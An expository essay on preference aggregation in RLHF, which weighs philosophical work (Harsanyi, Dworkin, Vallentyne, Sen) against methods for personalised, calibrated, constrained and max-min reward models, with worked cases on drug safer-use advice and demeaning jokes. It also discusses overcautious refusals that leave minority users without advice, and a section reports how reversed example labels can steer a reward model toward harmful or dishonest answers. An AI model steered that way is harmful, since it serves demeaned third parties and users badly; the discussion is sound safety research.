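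In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi uses drug addiction as a test case. He defines a person's interests by their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. An addict who decides after careful reflection to quit has an informed preference for quitting, even if their willpower keeps failing. If another addict reflects just as carefully and decides to continue, others have to accept that too. This supports frank advice, since people need facts about a drug to form an informed preference about it.

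But Harsanyi also gives the developer a defense for refusing. He thinks that forcing people not to damage themselves is justified only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders. People are generally free to decline to help, though, and nobody has to buy an alcoholic another drink. A model that refuses to give drug advice doesn't coerce anyone, so Mill's principle doesn't clearly forbid the refusal either. However, safer-use advice is closer to telling the alcoholic how strong the drink is than to buying it. Withholding that information may not reduce the drinking, and it leaves the drinker less able to judge the danger.

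Case B is harder to exclude than it looks. Although the joke needs outsiders as its target, a member of the group can reply that they only want to laugh, which is a preference about their own enjoyment. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good", and that a broad enough definition turns every external preference into a personal one. Chang suggests limiting goods to the holder's own sensory or physical experiences, but this doesn't clearly exclude laughter.

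Harsanyi's test for malice fits case B better because it depends on whether the pleasure comes from someone else's humiliation. A developer could check this by pairing the joke with an equally funny version that demeans nobody. If the group still picked the demeaning version 90% of the time, its members would presumably be enjoying the contempt. Excluding their ratings would cut the share of comparisons the joke wins from 26% to 10%.

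### Discounting a preference without ignoring it

Strict exclusion can leave everybody worse off. *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne, 1991) shows this with a choice of music. Robert can play either disco or opera for himself and Maria. He likes the sound of both equally, while Maria likes disco and gets nothing from the sound of opera. Robert also takes malicious pleasure in making her listen to music she dislikes. In example 2, Maria also has a suspect preference, a meddlesome wish that Robert listen to opera. Example 3 adds jazz, which neither of them enjoys hearing.

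The table gives each person's welfare twice. "Reconstructed" welfare leaves out whatever comes from malice or meddling, and full welfare includes it.

| Example | Music | Reconstructed: Robert | Reconstructed: Maria | Reconstructed: total | Full: Robert | Full: Maria | Full: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 | Opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
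| 2 and 3 | Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 and 3 | Opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| 3 only | Jazz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In example 1, disco and opera tie on full welfare, but only because Robert's malice makes up for Maria's lost pleasure. Vallentyne thinks disco is the only acceptable choice. In example 2, reconstructed welfare again favours disco, by 120 to 60, yet choosing it would be perverse because both Maria and Robert are better off with opera, all things considered.

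To handle both examples, Vallentyne proposes a rule called No Worsening. The rule starts with the option that is best on reconstructed welfare, rejects any option that would leave somebody with less full welfare than that one, and chooses among the rest by full welfare. In example 1 it rejects opera, because opera leaves Maria with 0 instead of 60. In example 2 it rejects nothing and selects opera. In example 3 jazz has the highest full total because Maria takes intense pleasure in making Robert listen to it. The rule rejects jazz because it leaves Robert with 50 instead of the 60 he would get from disco, and selects opera again.

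The rule gives clear answers in the two disputes over ratings. Suppose that in case A the frank advice gives each member of the minority 3 units of benefit, while disapproval makes everybody else 1 unit worse off. When all effects on welfare are counted, the advice lowers average welfare by 0.2 units per person. Without the disapproval, it raises the average by 0.6. No Worsening then rules out refusing to give the advice, because a refusal would make the minority worse off merely to avoid other people's disapproval. In case B, it rules out the demeaning joke however large the audience, because the joke would make its targets worse off. It could still allow the joke among friends who enjoy being teased, whereas a strict filter would give the audience's pleasure no weight even there.

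Vallentyne admits that the rule looks less plausible when many people would each have to give up a very significant benefit to satisfy it. It may also be impossible to separate the suspect part of someone's welfare from the rest, just as a joke's wit may be inseparable from its contempt. And applying the rule requires knowing how much each person gains or loses, which comparisons can't reliably reveal, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The rule is more useful for checking a proposed safety policy than for training a reward model directly.

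### The prude, the lewd and the book

In example 2, strictly filtering the preferences would block an outcome that both people want. Sen turned a similar clash into a paradox in 1970, and Chang works through it in detail. A society consists of a prude and a lewd person, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude doesn't want to read the book but is even more distressed at the thought of the lewd person enjoying it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would get still more pleasure from the prude's discomfort.

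| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it |
| The lewd person | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a society respects each person's right to decide what they read and also follows the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another whenever everybody prefers it.

1. If the choice is between the lewd person reading the book and nobody reading it, only the lewd person's reading is at stake. The lewd person wants to read it, so that outcome ranks above nobody reading it.
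2. If the choice is between nobody reading it and the prude reading it, only the prude's reading is at stake. The prude would rather not, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it.
3. If the choice is between the prude reading it and the lewd person reading it, both of them prefer that the prude reads it. By the Pareto principle, that outcome ranks higher.

The ranking now runs in a circle. Whatever society picks, another outcome ranks above it.

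Ignoring external preferences breaks the circle at the third step. If each person's view counts only about their own reading, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't. But this overrules a preference they share. Chang prefers a solution by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which lets people trade their rights. The prude promises to read the book and the lewd person promises not to. Each person lets their external preference override their own personal preference, but not the other person's.

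Sen doubted that anyone could make sure the prude read the book, and added that a person with liberal principles might turn down such a deal. Chang treats the first point as a practical obstacle. He replies to the second that somebody who refuses the deal on principle doesn't prefer its outcome, all things considered, so the preference for it is not unanimous. A liberal can therefore give way to external preferences when everyone whose rights are at stake agrees, but the targets in case B have not agreed.

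*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to people who rate AI answers. Each rater's preferences are protected between answers that differ only in something private to that rater. Mishra concludes that a democratic procedure that follows unanimous preferences can protect the private preferences of at most one rater, and therefore that RLHF can't align a model with everybody.

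Mishra's illustration uses two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks the neutral statement first, the accusation second and the denial last. Rater B ranks the denial first, the neutral statement second and the accusation last. These rankings don't create a paradox, because the raters agree only that the neutral statement beats the accusation, and B's ranking fits both that agreement and the two rights Mishra invokes. To reproduce Sen's circle, B would have to rank the accusation first, the denial second and the neutral statement last.

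The theorem doesn't depend on the example, but it proves less than Mishra claims. It rules out a procedure that works for every possible combination of preferences, and a particular group of raters may not have the meddlesome combination that causes trouble. It also applies only when some choices are private to one person, and what a model tells all its users about a political party isn't private to anyone. The paradox becomes a practical concern when users have their own settings. If every adult could switch frank drug advice on or off, and people cared more about each other's settings than about their own, a circle like Sen's could arise. A developer who counted only people's preferences about their own settings would avoid it.

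### Sympathy, sorting and side effects

A filter on external preferences excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. Chang defends excluding them all on the ground that sympathy is often partial. A white person who bears Black people no ill will may still take more pleasure in the success of other white people, and counting that pleasure would bias policy in their favour. People who would have benefited from others' sympathy still have their own preferences counted.

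That defence assumes that everyone affected has a vote, but some of them are often missing from the rater pool. The targets of a joke may not be in it, and a pet whose owner asks about physical punishment never can be. Other people's sympathy may then be the only sign of the harm in the data. A developer can keep that sympathy in the data by treating it as evidence of harm. A rater who thinks that a joke would humiliate its targets is expressing a wish, but is also making a claim about harm that can be true or false. The developer can use the claim to train a cost model and keep the wish out of the reward model.

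Someone also has to decide which preferences are suspect. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, argues that any standard for comparing people's claims has to come from outside their preferences. Harsanyi's appeal to what people would want if they were better informed therefore invites paternalism, because officials can claim that everybody "truly" prefers the policy they themselves favour. In case A, a developer could announce that drug users' informed preference is to abstain, and discount everything they chose. Harsanyi would object because he requires the drug users' own careful judgement, but a developer who has only their clicks has no record of it.

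The problem is less serious for offensive preferences, which de Vita agrees should not decide how a state uses force. Writing a safety floor also requires the developer to make contested judgements. Whom a preference is about is at least a narrower question than whether an answer is harmful, but whether the preference is malicious is not much narrower. Case B depends on that judgement about malice.

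A third objection is that most speech affects other people, so hardly any preference about a chatbot's answers is purely personal. Chang replies that side effects don't make a preference external. A taste for music benefits people born with musical talent, but music lovers don't listen in order to benefit them. By the same reasoning, a drug user's wish for frank advice remains personal even if a fourteen-year-old might read the advice. The developer still has to weigh the danger to the fourteen-year-old separately. Filtering preferences can't replace a limit on harm, because an innocent preference can have terrible effects.

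Whether a preference about a reclaimed slur is personal or external depends on the setting. If members of the group want to use the word among themselves, their preference is about their own conversation. An outsider who wants to stop them has an external preference. An outsider who doesn't want the model to use the word when answering their own questions has a personal one, like the person who would rather not walk past pornography.

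### Rating for oneself and rating for everyone

All of this requires the developer to know what a rating is about. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the usual pairwise comparisons give raters no way to separate their personal preferences from their view of the public good. A rater who picks the refusal in case A may want it for themselves, for drug users, or for children who might be reading.

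Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 survey responses in which people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Guardrails came up in 11% of the responses. Of the people who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. Some respondents wrote about themselves, such as one who wanted answers that fitted their religious views, while others wrote about everybody, such as one who told the model not to help terrorists. A few recognised that what users want can differ from the greater good. Many set a default and an exception, for instance no abusive language unless the user explicitly asks for it. People can evidently distinguish what they want for themselves from what they want for everybody when they have room to explain.

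Dworkin saw the same difficulty in elections, where a ballot doesn't separate a voter's personal preferences from their external ones. Chang explains that Dworkin therefore wanted rights to certain liberties, which would block decisions that external preferences had probably produced. A developer could similarly write permissions as well as prohibitions into its safety policy. A rule that adults may always get accurate information about risks to their own health would protect the minority in case A without anyone having to examine the majority's motives.

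The more direct remedy is to ask raters two questions about each pair: "Which answer would you want if you had asked this?" and "Which answer should the model give to anyone who asks?" Only answers to the first would train the reward model. The first question also needs an "I would never ask this" option, because raters with no personal stake would otherwise have to choose, and would probably choose the answer they think others should get. The developer could consult answers to the second question when revising its safety policy, where raters' reasons for a common rule would be relevant.

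The format is practical. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed 100 university students pairs of answers to questions from online platforms. The students judged which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. Both questions appeared on the same page, with instructions to treat them as separate judgements. The study didn't ask raters to distinguish between themselves and everyone else, which may be harder.

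Careful wording also doesn't guarantee that raters will answer the question they were asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings reward features raters weren't asked to judge, such as length and an assertive tone. If the frank advice is long and confident and the refusal is one apologetic line, ratings on both questions may mostly reflect that difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should establish what a rating measures before aggregating it, and should build checks into their datasets. Here, a developer could match the two answers for length and tone, and include some pairs where most people would clearly want one answer for themselves and another for everyone.

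Raters may also change their answers once they learn that only the first question affects the reward model. Someone who wants drug users to get a refusal can claim to want one personally. In case B, the group doesn't have to lie, because its members do want the demeaning joke for themselves. The developer can use the two questions to uncover external preferences in case A, but in case B still has to judge what the raters are enjoying.

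## The case for a separate reward model for each group

If a developer knows how each rater would want their own questions answered, it may not need to average the ratings. It can give people who want frank drug advice a model that offers it, and give everyone else a model that refuses. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for tailoring models to each individual user, because averaging produces "preference mediocrity", a reward model that fits almost nobody.

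Gârbacea imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so the pooled model learns to be direct. The more traits people differ on, the fewer of them the model suits on every trait. If the same split held independently for formality and length, a model that followed the majority each time would suit only 22% of users on all three traits.

In the worked example, a pooled model trained with a low KL weight almost always gives the majority's answer, which matches the raters' own choices 74% of the time. A separate model for each group could match them 90% of the time. The match rate would rise from 10% to 90% for the minority and stay at 90% for the majority. For this reason, Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This is a strong argument in case A, but in case B it is true only of the raters, because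 it leaves out the people the jokes demean.

### Bounds on what may vary

Gârbacea proposes personalising models only within limits, an idea that goes back to Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) in *Personalisation within bounds*. They observed that RLHF already adapts models to the crowdworkers who supply the ratings. In one early project five contractors provided half the data, and in another about 20 workers provided 80%. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and would rather have developers adapt models to users openly.

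Both frameworks have three tiers, but Kirk and colleagues sort mainly by who decides, and Gârbacea sorts by what the behaviour affects.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Gârbacea |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Content that is very likely illegal, which the company supplying the model must block | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |
| In between | Restrictions and requirements chosen by the company supplying the model or the application | Value-laden or sensitive topics and vulnerable users, with transparency and user control |
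| Free to vary | Whatever the user prefers within the other two tiers | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |

In the 2023 framework, users can't override companies and nobody can override the legal tier, so a company decides whether to allow safer-use advice where it is lawful. Kirk and colleagues suggest that companies can respond to requests in the middle tier with a warning or an offer of support instead of a refusal, which would suit case A. But a demeaning joke is also lawful in many places, so a company could permit that too. Kirk and colleagues think a rude or sarcastic model may be acceptable and a racist one risks serious harm, but they leave open what principles companies should use to set their limits.

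Gârbacea is firmer about case B, because content that harms third parties stays off limits whatever the user prefers. The framework is ambiguous about case A. The table above follows Gârbacea's, which mentions harm to third parties and so leaves safer-use advice in the middle tier. But the accompanying text extends the fixed tier to content that could harm users themselves, which might include the advice. The fixed tier also includes safety-critical information, and a drug user could fairly say that facts about overdose qualify. Calling a behaviour universal means that every group gets the same treatment, but it doesn't tell the developer whether the model should give advice or refuse.

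### Sorting raters into groups

A developer can define groups by asking raters about themselves, or it can look for people who rate alike. A simple clustering procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the raters at random into a chosen number of groups.
2. Train one reward model on each group's comparisons.
3. Move each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until hardly anybody moves.

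If this separates the two groups in case A, the minority's reward model will score the frank advice 2.2 points above the refusal, whereas the pooled model scored it 1.05 points below. Starting from even odds with a KL weight of 1, the minority's language model gives the advice 90% of the time. However, the minority's reward model still averages preferences within the group. At a KL weight of 0.1, the language model gives the advice practically always, although members of the group chose the refusal in a tenth of their comparisons.

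Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out two weaknesses of fixed groups. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may not supply enough ratings to train a reliable model.

### Inferring a reward model from a few ratings

Other methods estimate what each user wants rather than what a group wants. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into two families. The first feeds information about the user into a shared reward model. Variational preference learning, for example, compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers (a latent variable), which the reward model takes as input alongside the question and the answer. The second gives each user some parameters of their own. PAL, for example, describes each user as a blend of a few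 typical raters.

Cai and colleagues' own method belongs to the second family. It scores an answer as a weighted sum of shared base functions:

user's score = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + w₂ × φ₂(answer)

The functions φ₁ and φ₂ are the same for everybody, and only the weights differ between users. Suppose φ₁ scores the frank advice 2 points above the refusal and φ₂ scores it 3 points below. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favours the advice by 1.5 points, and a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 favours the refusal by the same margin.

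A new user may supply only a handful of ratings, so training simulates that situation. For each user in turn, it adjusts a shared set of starting weights on a tenth of the user's comparisons and tests the result on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the base functions so that later adjustments work better, emphasizing users whose choices are hard to predict.

The gains from personalised reward models were small. Cai and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, using 1,287 users with about six conversations each. It predicted 65.3% of choices, against 64.4% for one pooled reward model, and most rival personalised methods did no better than the pooled one. On summaries of Reddit posts, with many more comparisons per user, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that current reward models fall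 far short of what is possible on user-specific preferences. For the minority in case A, these results are a reason to prefer group models to individual ones where the group actually agrees, since its members can pool their ratings.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model whose preferences a developer can change without retraining. The developer places example comparisons in the model's input, and the model infers from them what kind of answer to favour. It gives each answer a utility and a confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' utilities into the probability that one is preferred, and the confidences determine how uncertain that probability is. During training, a penalty pulls this estimate towards complete uncertainty, strongly when there is one example and more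 weakly as examples accumulate.

When the examples reflect conflicting preferences, the model's verdicts are mixed too. Hong and colleagues reversed a varying share of the example labels and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on a set of moral dilemmas. That rate differed from the share of reversed labels by an average of 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. A developer could therefore switch between group standards, or blend them, by changing the examples.

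### Matching the split without group labels

Halpern and colleagues' 2025 paper avoids both group labels and user histories. It trains several reward functions, gives each a weight, and asks whether together they reproduce the raters' split on every pair of answers. They call this property pairwise calibration. If reward functions with a combined weight of 26% rank the frank advice above the refusal, and 26% of raters do too, the set is calibrated on that pair. Across many pairs, the error is

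average of (weight of functions preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

Suppose 26% of raters prefer the frank advice to the refusal and, on an unrelated question, 60% prefer a short answer to a long one. A single reward function that follows both majorities is off by 26 points on the first pair and 40 on the second, which gives an error of about 0.11. The table shows two sets of functions with no error.

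| What the function prefers | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, short answer | 26% | 0% |
| Advice, long answer | 0% | 26% |
| Refusal, short answer | 34% | 60% |
| Refusal, long answer | 40% | 14% |

Everybody who wants the advice likes short answers in set 1 and long answers in set 2. Both sets fit the vote shares, and Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same shares. The method therefore represents the disagreement without showing who disagrees, so a developer that uses it can't claim to have found the drug users' reward model.

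Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. They train a first reward model on the vote shares, measure its error, train a second on that remaining error, choose new weights for both, and repeat. On four datasets, two to four reward models often gave a lower error than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison is fairly favorable to the set because it counts only which answer a reward model ranks higher and ignores the size of the score gap, which a well-trained pooled model already uses to express a 26% split. The set adds several coherent rankings, each of which can train its own language model.

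The developer still has to decide which language model answers. It can show the user several answers, let the user pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Drawing at random would produce a demeaning joke 26% of the time in case B, the same unwelcome result as a single model that reproduces the split. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

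They also offer a way to remove extreme reward functions. A function's disagreement score is the chance that it contradicts a randomly chosen rater on a randomly chosen pair, and the developer can drop functions that score far above the lowest achievable score. Suppose the cutoff is twice the lowest score. On data consisting only of case B's jokes, the function that favours demeaning jokes scores 74% and the best function scores 26%, so the first is removed. But the same cutoff would remove the function that favours frank advice in case A. If the data are more ordinary, with perhaps one pair in twenty about such jokes, and every function contradicts a quarter of raters on the rest, the two scores are about 27% and 25%, so both functions stay. Pruning therefore catches a function that disagrees with people about nearly everything, but misses one that favours demeaning jokes and is otherwise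 ordinary.

### One limit for every group

The methods so far supply variation without bounds. Constrained training, which Safe RLHF uses to set a price on harm, can supply the bounds. For each group g, the developer would

maximise average r_g − β × KL, subject to average cost ≤ d

where r_g is the group's own reward model, while the cost model and the limit d are the same for every group. Chittepu and colleagues write out the version with a single reward model.

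The design is computationally demanding but feasible. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for the large amount of memory and computation its three models require. Ten groups would need ten reward models and ten language models, plus the shared cost model, but groups can share most of these parameters. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of small add-on modules from one graphics processor. Chittepu and colleagues' own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates each answer.

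Suppose both cases have the costs from the Safe RLHF example, which are 2 for the contested answer and −1 for the alternative, with a limit d of 0. The minority makes up 20% of users, all users ask equally often, the language models start with even odds between the two answers, and the KL weight is 1. The outcome depends on what the limit applies to.

| Cost of the contested answer | Limit applies to | How often the minority's model gives it |
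|---|---|---|
| 2 | The average over all users | 90% |
| 2 | The average within each group | 33% |
| 2 | Every single answer | 0% |
| −0.5 | Any of these | 90% |

In the first row, the majority's model gives the contested answer so rarely that its average cost is −0.7. That model serves 80% of users, so its average outweighs the minority model's 1.7. In case B, the developer would meet its safety target even though one group got demeaning jokes nine times out of ten, because the other users got harmless ones. In the second row, each group's model has to meet the limit on its own, so the contested answer appears a third of the time, as in that example, however much the group likes it.

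A separate reward model therefore resolves case A only if the cost model scores safer-use advice as acceptable, as in the last row. Otherwise, the minority still doesn't reliably get the advice, even with its own reward model. The outcome still depends on who writes the safety policy.

Case B requires a cost model that counts harm to people outside the conversation. If a developer asks raters whether an answer would hurt the person reading it, the joke will look harmless because its readers enjoy it, and the last row will apply. Even when the cost model counts harm to the joke's targets, only a limit on every answer keeps the joke out completely.

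The developer also shouldn't take the shared limit from pooled preferences. Lin and Brown showed that the largest group's tastes can dominate these, and in the combined design those tastes would be built into every group's model as safety limits. When Lin and Brown added a reward learned from a mixed crowd to the reward for a new task, the result also depended heavily on the weight given to the crowd's reward. With separate harm labels, the developer at least asks raters about harm.

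A shared limit can coexist with stricter personal ones. *SafeCRS* (2026) studies chatbots that recommend films and games. It scores the risk of 24,408 films and 9,722 games according to each user's traits, so a title can be unsuitable for one person and fine for another. In case A, somebody trying to quit could ask for a model that always refuses, without affecting anyone else. A hard limit would serve that person better than the training method in *SafeCRS*, which adds a safety score to a relevance score and so could let high relevance offset some risk.

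### Steering a reward model towards harm

These methods are useful to a minority because they are flexible, but that also makes them easy to misuse. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two sets of examples about safety and honesty, so that the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer. Their reward model followed the reversed standard on up to 89% of new pairs. Conventional reward models can't do this, because their input doesn't change the standard they learned in training. Hong and colleagues rightly present the result as evidence of steerability, but it also means that a few dozen ratings from the group in case B might be enough to build a reward model that favours contempt.

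Recent personalised reward models often have nothing to stop this. Cai and colleagues say their framework does not explicitly enforce safety constraints, and suggest adding them in training or pairing the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters answers. They tested only how well reward models predict choices, not what a language model trained on those rewards would write.

Personalisation can weaken safety even when nobody asks for harm. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) started from a reward model optimised for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On two of three datasets, the model predicted those preferences better but became substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. On the third, users differed little, so the model had little to learn and its judgement of safety and reasoning declined only slightly. The study calls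 this loss a "personalization tax". A developer could avoid some of it by using a cost model that is never trained on personal preferences to judge safety.

The language model also needs safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests chatbots that remember earlier conversations and explains that benign personal details can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. More information about a user doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement of what the user intends. This is a problem for case A, where the safest advice depends on such details.

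### Limits that authorised people can adjust

Some developers may want to vary the limit as well as the reward. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, propose written safety settings, in which an organisation describes in ordinary language what its model may and may not produce. The model's supplier reviews the description and changes it where necessary. The approved text then goes into the model's standing instructions, which the organisation's users can't edit.

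One of their test settings is a game studio that permits graphic fights but not severed limbs. Another is a publisher for Arab and Islamic readers that forbids alcohol, and when asked for a story about somebody who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a place that serves juice, coffee and tea.

To train a model to follow such texts, Zhang and colleagues defined eight categories of risk. Allowing or forbidding each one gives 256 combinations, and ten ways of wording them give 2,560 settings. They paired each training request with some settings that allowed it and others that didn't, generated several answers, and scored each with error points. A forbidden risk added the most points, failing to address the request added fewer, and a permitted risk added the fewest. Training then favoured the answers with fewer points.

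On requests covered by familiar settings, the researchers' trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gave a helpful answer within the rules 52.0% of the time and a helpful answer that broke them 5.2% of the time. For the ordinary model, given the same settings and five worked examples, the rates were 28.6% and 1.8%. Training therefore nearly doubled the first rate and nearly tripled the second. The researchers kept three categories out of training, including drugs, to test whether the model could follow settings about unfamiliar risks. On those categories, the trained model's rates were 42.8% and 8.0%. A service that relied on a drug setting the model wasn't trained on would need a second check on the answers.

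For case A, this arrangement has an advantage over any method based on ratings. A charity that works with drug users could apply for a setting that permits safer-use advice, and it could check that its clients are adults, which a chatbot open to everyone can't easily do. In case B, a comedy website could apply for a setting that permits demeaning jokes and truthfully report that its audience wants them. The review therefore needs a rule about outsiders that no applicant can negotiate away.

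Later work gives developers finer control. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) has a model reason through a hierarchy of risk categories and apply a different type of response to each, instead of only answering or refusing. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) puts the written setting into the reward model, which returns a graded score suitable for reinforcement learning. A developer could use it to train towards a group's standard without collecting ratings from the group. A reviewer can also see what a group is asking for more easily from a written standard, such as "jokes may demean outsiders", than from 64 example comparisons.

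### Entrenched views and answers that travel

A model that gives people what they already like may make them like it more. Kirk and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which users can rate only the answers they see, and their ratings then narrow what they see next. They compare the danger to forums for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a partner, where repeated contact with like-minded people draws members further in. Case B fits this worry closely, because the group's own model would make demeaning jokes normal for members who would see them at most occasionally under the pooled model.

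Gârbacea accepts the risk but replies that a single model also shapes opinion, by pushing everyone towards the same view. The paper cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Gârbacea would require personalised models to keep showing users a range of perspectives, and points out that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble. This is a reasonable answer for politics, but it helps less in case B, where a more varied supply of jokes would still include the demeaning ones. In case A, the danger is that the model keeps treating somebody as a drug user after they have stopped. Letting users see, correct and reset their profiles, as Gârbacea proposes, would help with that.

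The more serious difficulty is that text spreads beyond the group that asked for it. Kirk and colleagues describe a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk and posts them on social media, where they are read by women who never chose that model. Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects therefore can't depend only on who is in the conversation. A cost model also has to estimate who is likely to read an answer, and a request for fifty jokes formatted as posts is a fairly good sign that they will be posted.

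Group members and outsiders want reclaimed slurs treated in opposite ways, so these words seem like an ideal use for group models. But a shared cost model that receives only the text scores a word the same whoever is speaking. The developer must then block the word for members or allow it for everyone, unless the model also receives information about who is asking. Collecting that information has risks. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly innocuous preferences, and in case A the group label itself records that somebody may use illegal drugs. Some of the people whom a separate model would serve best therefore have good reason not to be identified as members of the group.

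Separate models are also harder to check. Kirk and colleagues note that a regulator would struggle to evaluate a system that changes with each user's feedback. Gârbacea answers that the fixed tier is the same for everyone, so auditors can still hold every model to it. This auditing works better for a few group models than for personal ones, because a developer can run its full set of safety tests on each of four group models but can test only a sample of a million personal models.

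## The case for protecting the worst-served group

To give each group its own model, a developer must know who belongs to which group, and some users have good reason not to disclose this. Egalitarians argue that if everyone shares one model, the developer should not abandon any group. On this view, when the model serves one group badly, the developer should raise that group's score first, even if the average score falls.

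The argument is that good answers for one user don't make up for bad answers for another. Averaging lets a slight benefit to 80 people outweigh a serious loss to 20, although the 20 get nothing in exchange. The college admissions chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant is an example. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds that the loss can build up in AI agents, because a pooled reward model that favours the majority biases each step of a long task in the same direction.

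### Training for whoever is worst off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this view into a training method. They began with what they call an impossibility result about pooled reward models. For each group, they compared the best possible model for that group with the model trained on everyone's ratings, scoring both by the group's own reward function. They proved that the group's loss is at least

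constant × ε × (1 − the group's share of the raters)

where ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With only two groups, it is the difference between their pick rates, which is 0.8 in the worked example. The minority makes up 20% of raters, so its minimum loss is four times the majority's.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for a result showing that averaging preferences imposes some loss on a distinctive group, and that the minimum loss rises as the group's share falls. The result doesn't show that a different shared model could avoid a loss for every group. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared model can satisfy both, so max-min training can only change which group bears the loss.

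The method first clusters raters who judge alike and learns a reward model for each group. Training then maximises

(lowest average r_g of any group) − β × KL

where r_g is the reward model of group g. In each round, the developer calculates every group's average score under the current language model and updates the model towards the reward model of the lowest-scoring group. When another group becomes the worst off, the updates switch to that group.

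In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a pooled reward model produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. Max-min training could satisfy both groups because their preferences are compatible, unlike those in cases A and B.

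A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 in place of the raters. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a pooled reward model predicted only 42% of the smaller group's choices, which is worse than chance. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original model when GPT-4 judged them using each group's preferences.

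| Groups | Pooled, A ten times larger | Pooled, equal numbers | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Pair 1, group B | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Pair 2, group A | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Pair 2, group B | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, group A | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Pair 3, group B | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

With lopsided numbers, pooled training left group B worse off than no training at all. Max-min training helped group B in every pair and didn't hurt group A. But the paper describes training the group reward models on equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, max-min gained 2 to 8 points for group B and 1 or 2 for group A. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains may be noise.

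### Very small minorities

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training brought the two groups close to parity only once the minority reached about 20%. The weakness lies in the group reward models, because the bound on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons used to train it. A group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons therefore has a bound ten times as large as the full dataset would give. Max-min training may then correctly prioritize this group but use a poor estimate of what its members want.

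To remedy this, they learn a set of shared traits from everyone's ratings and describe each group by the weight it gives each trait. The traits resemble the shared base functions that Cai and colleagues used for individual users. The table shows the resulting language models' scores, from 0 to 1, under the minority's true preferences. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brief answers, the minority mainly wanted long explanations in a Socratic style, and both put some weight on correctness.

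| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
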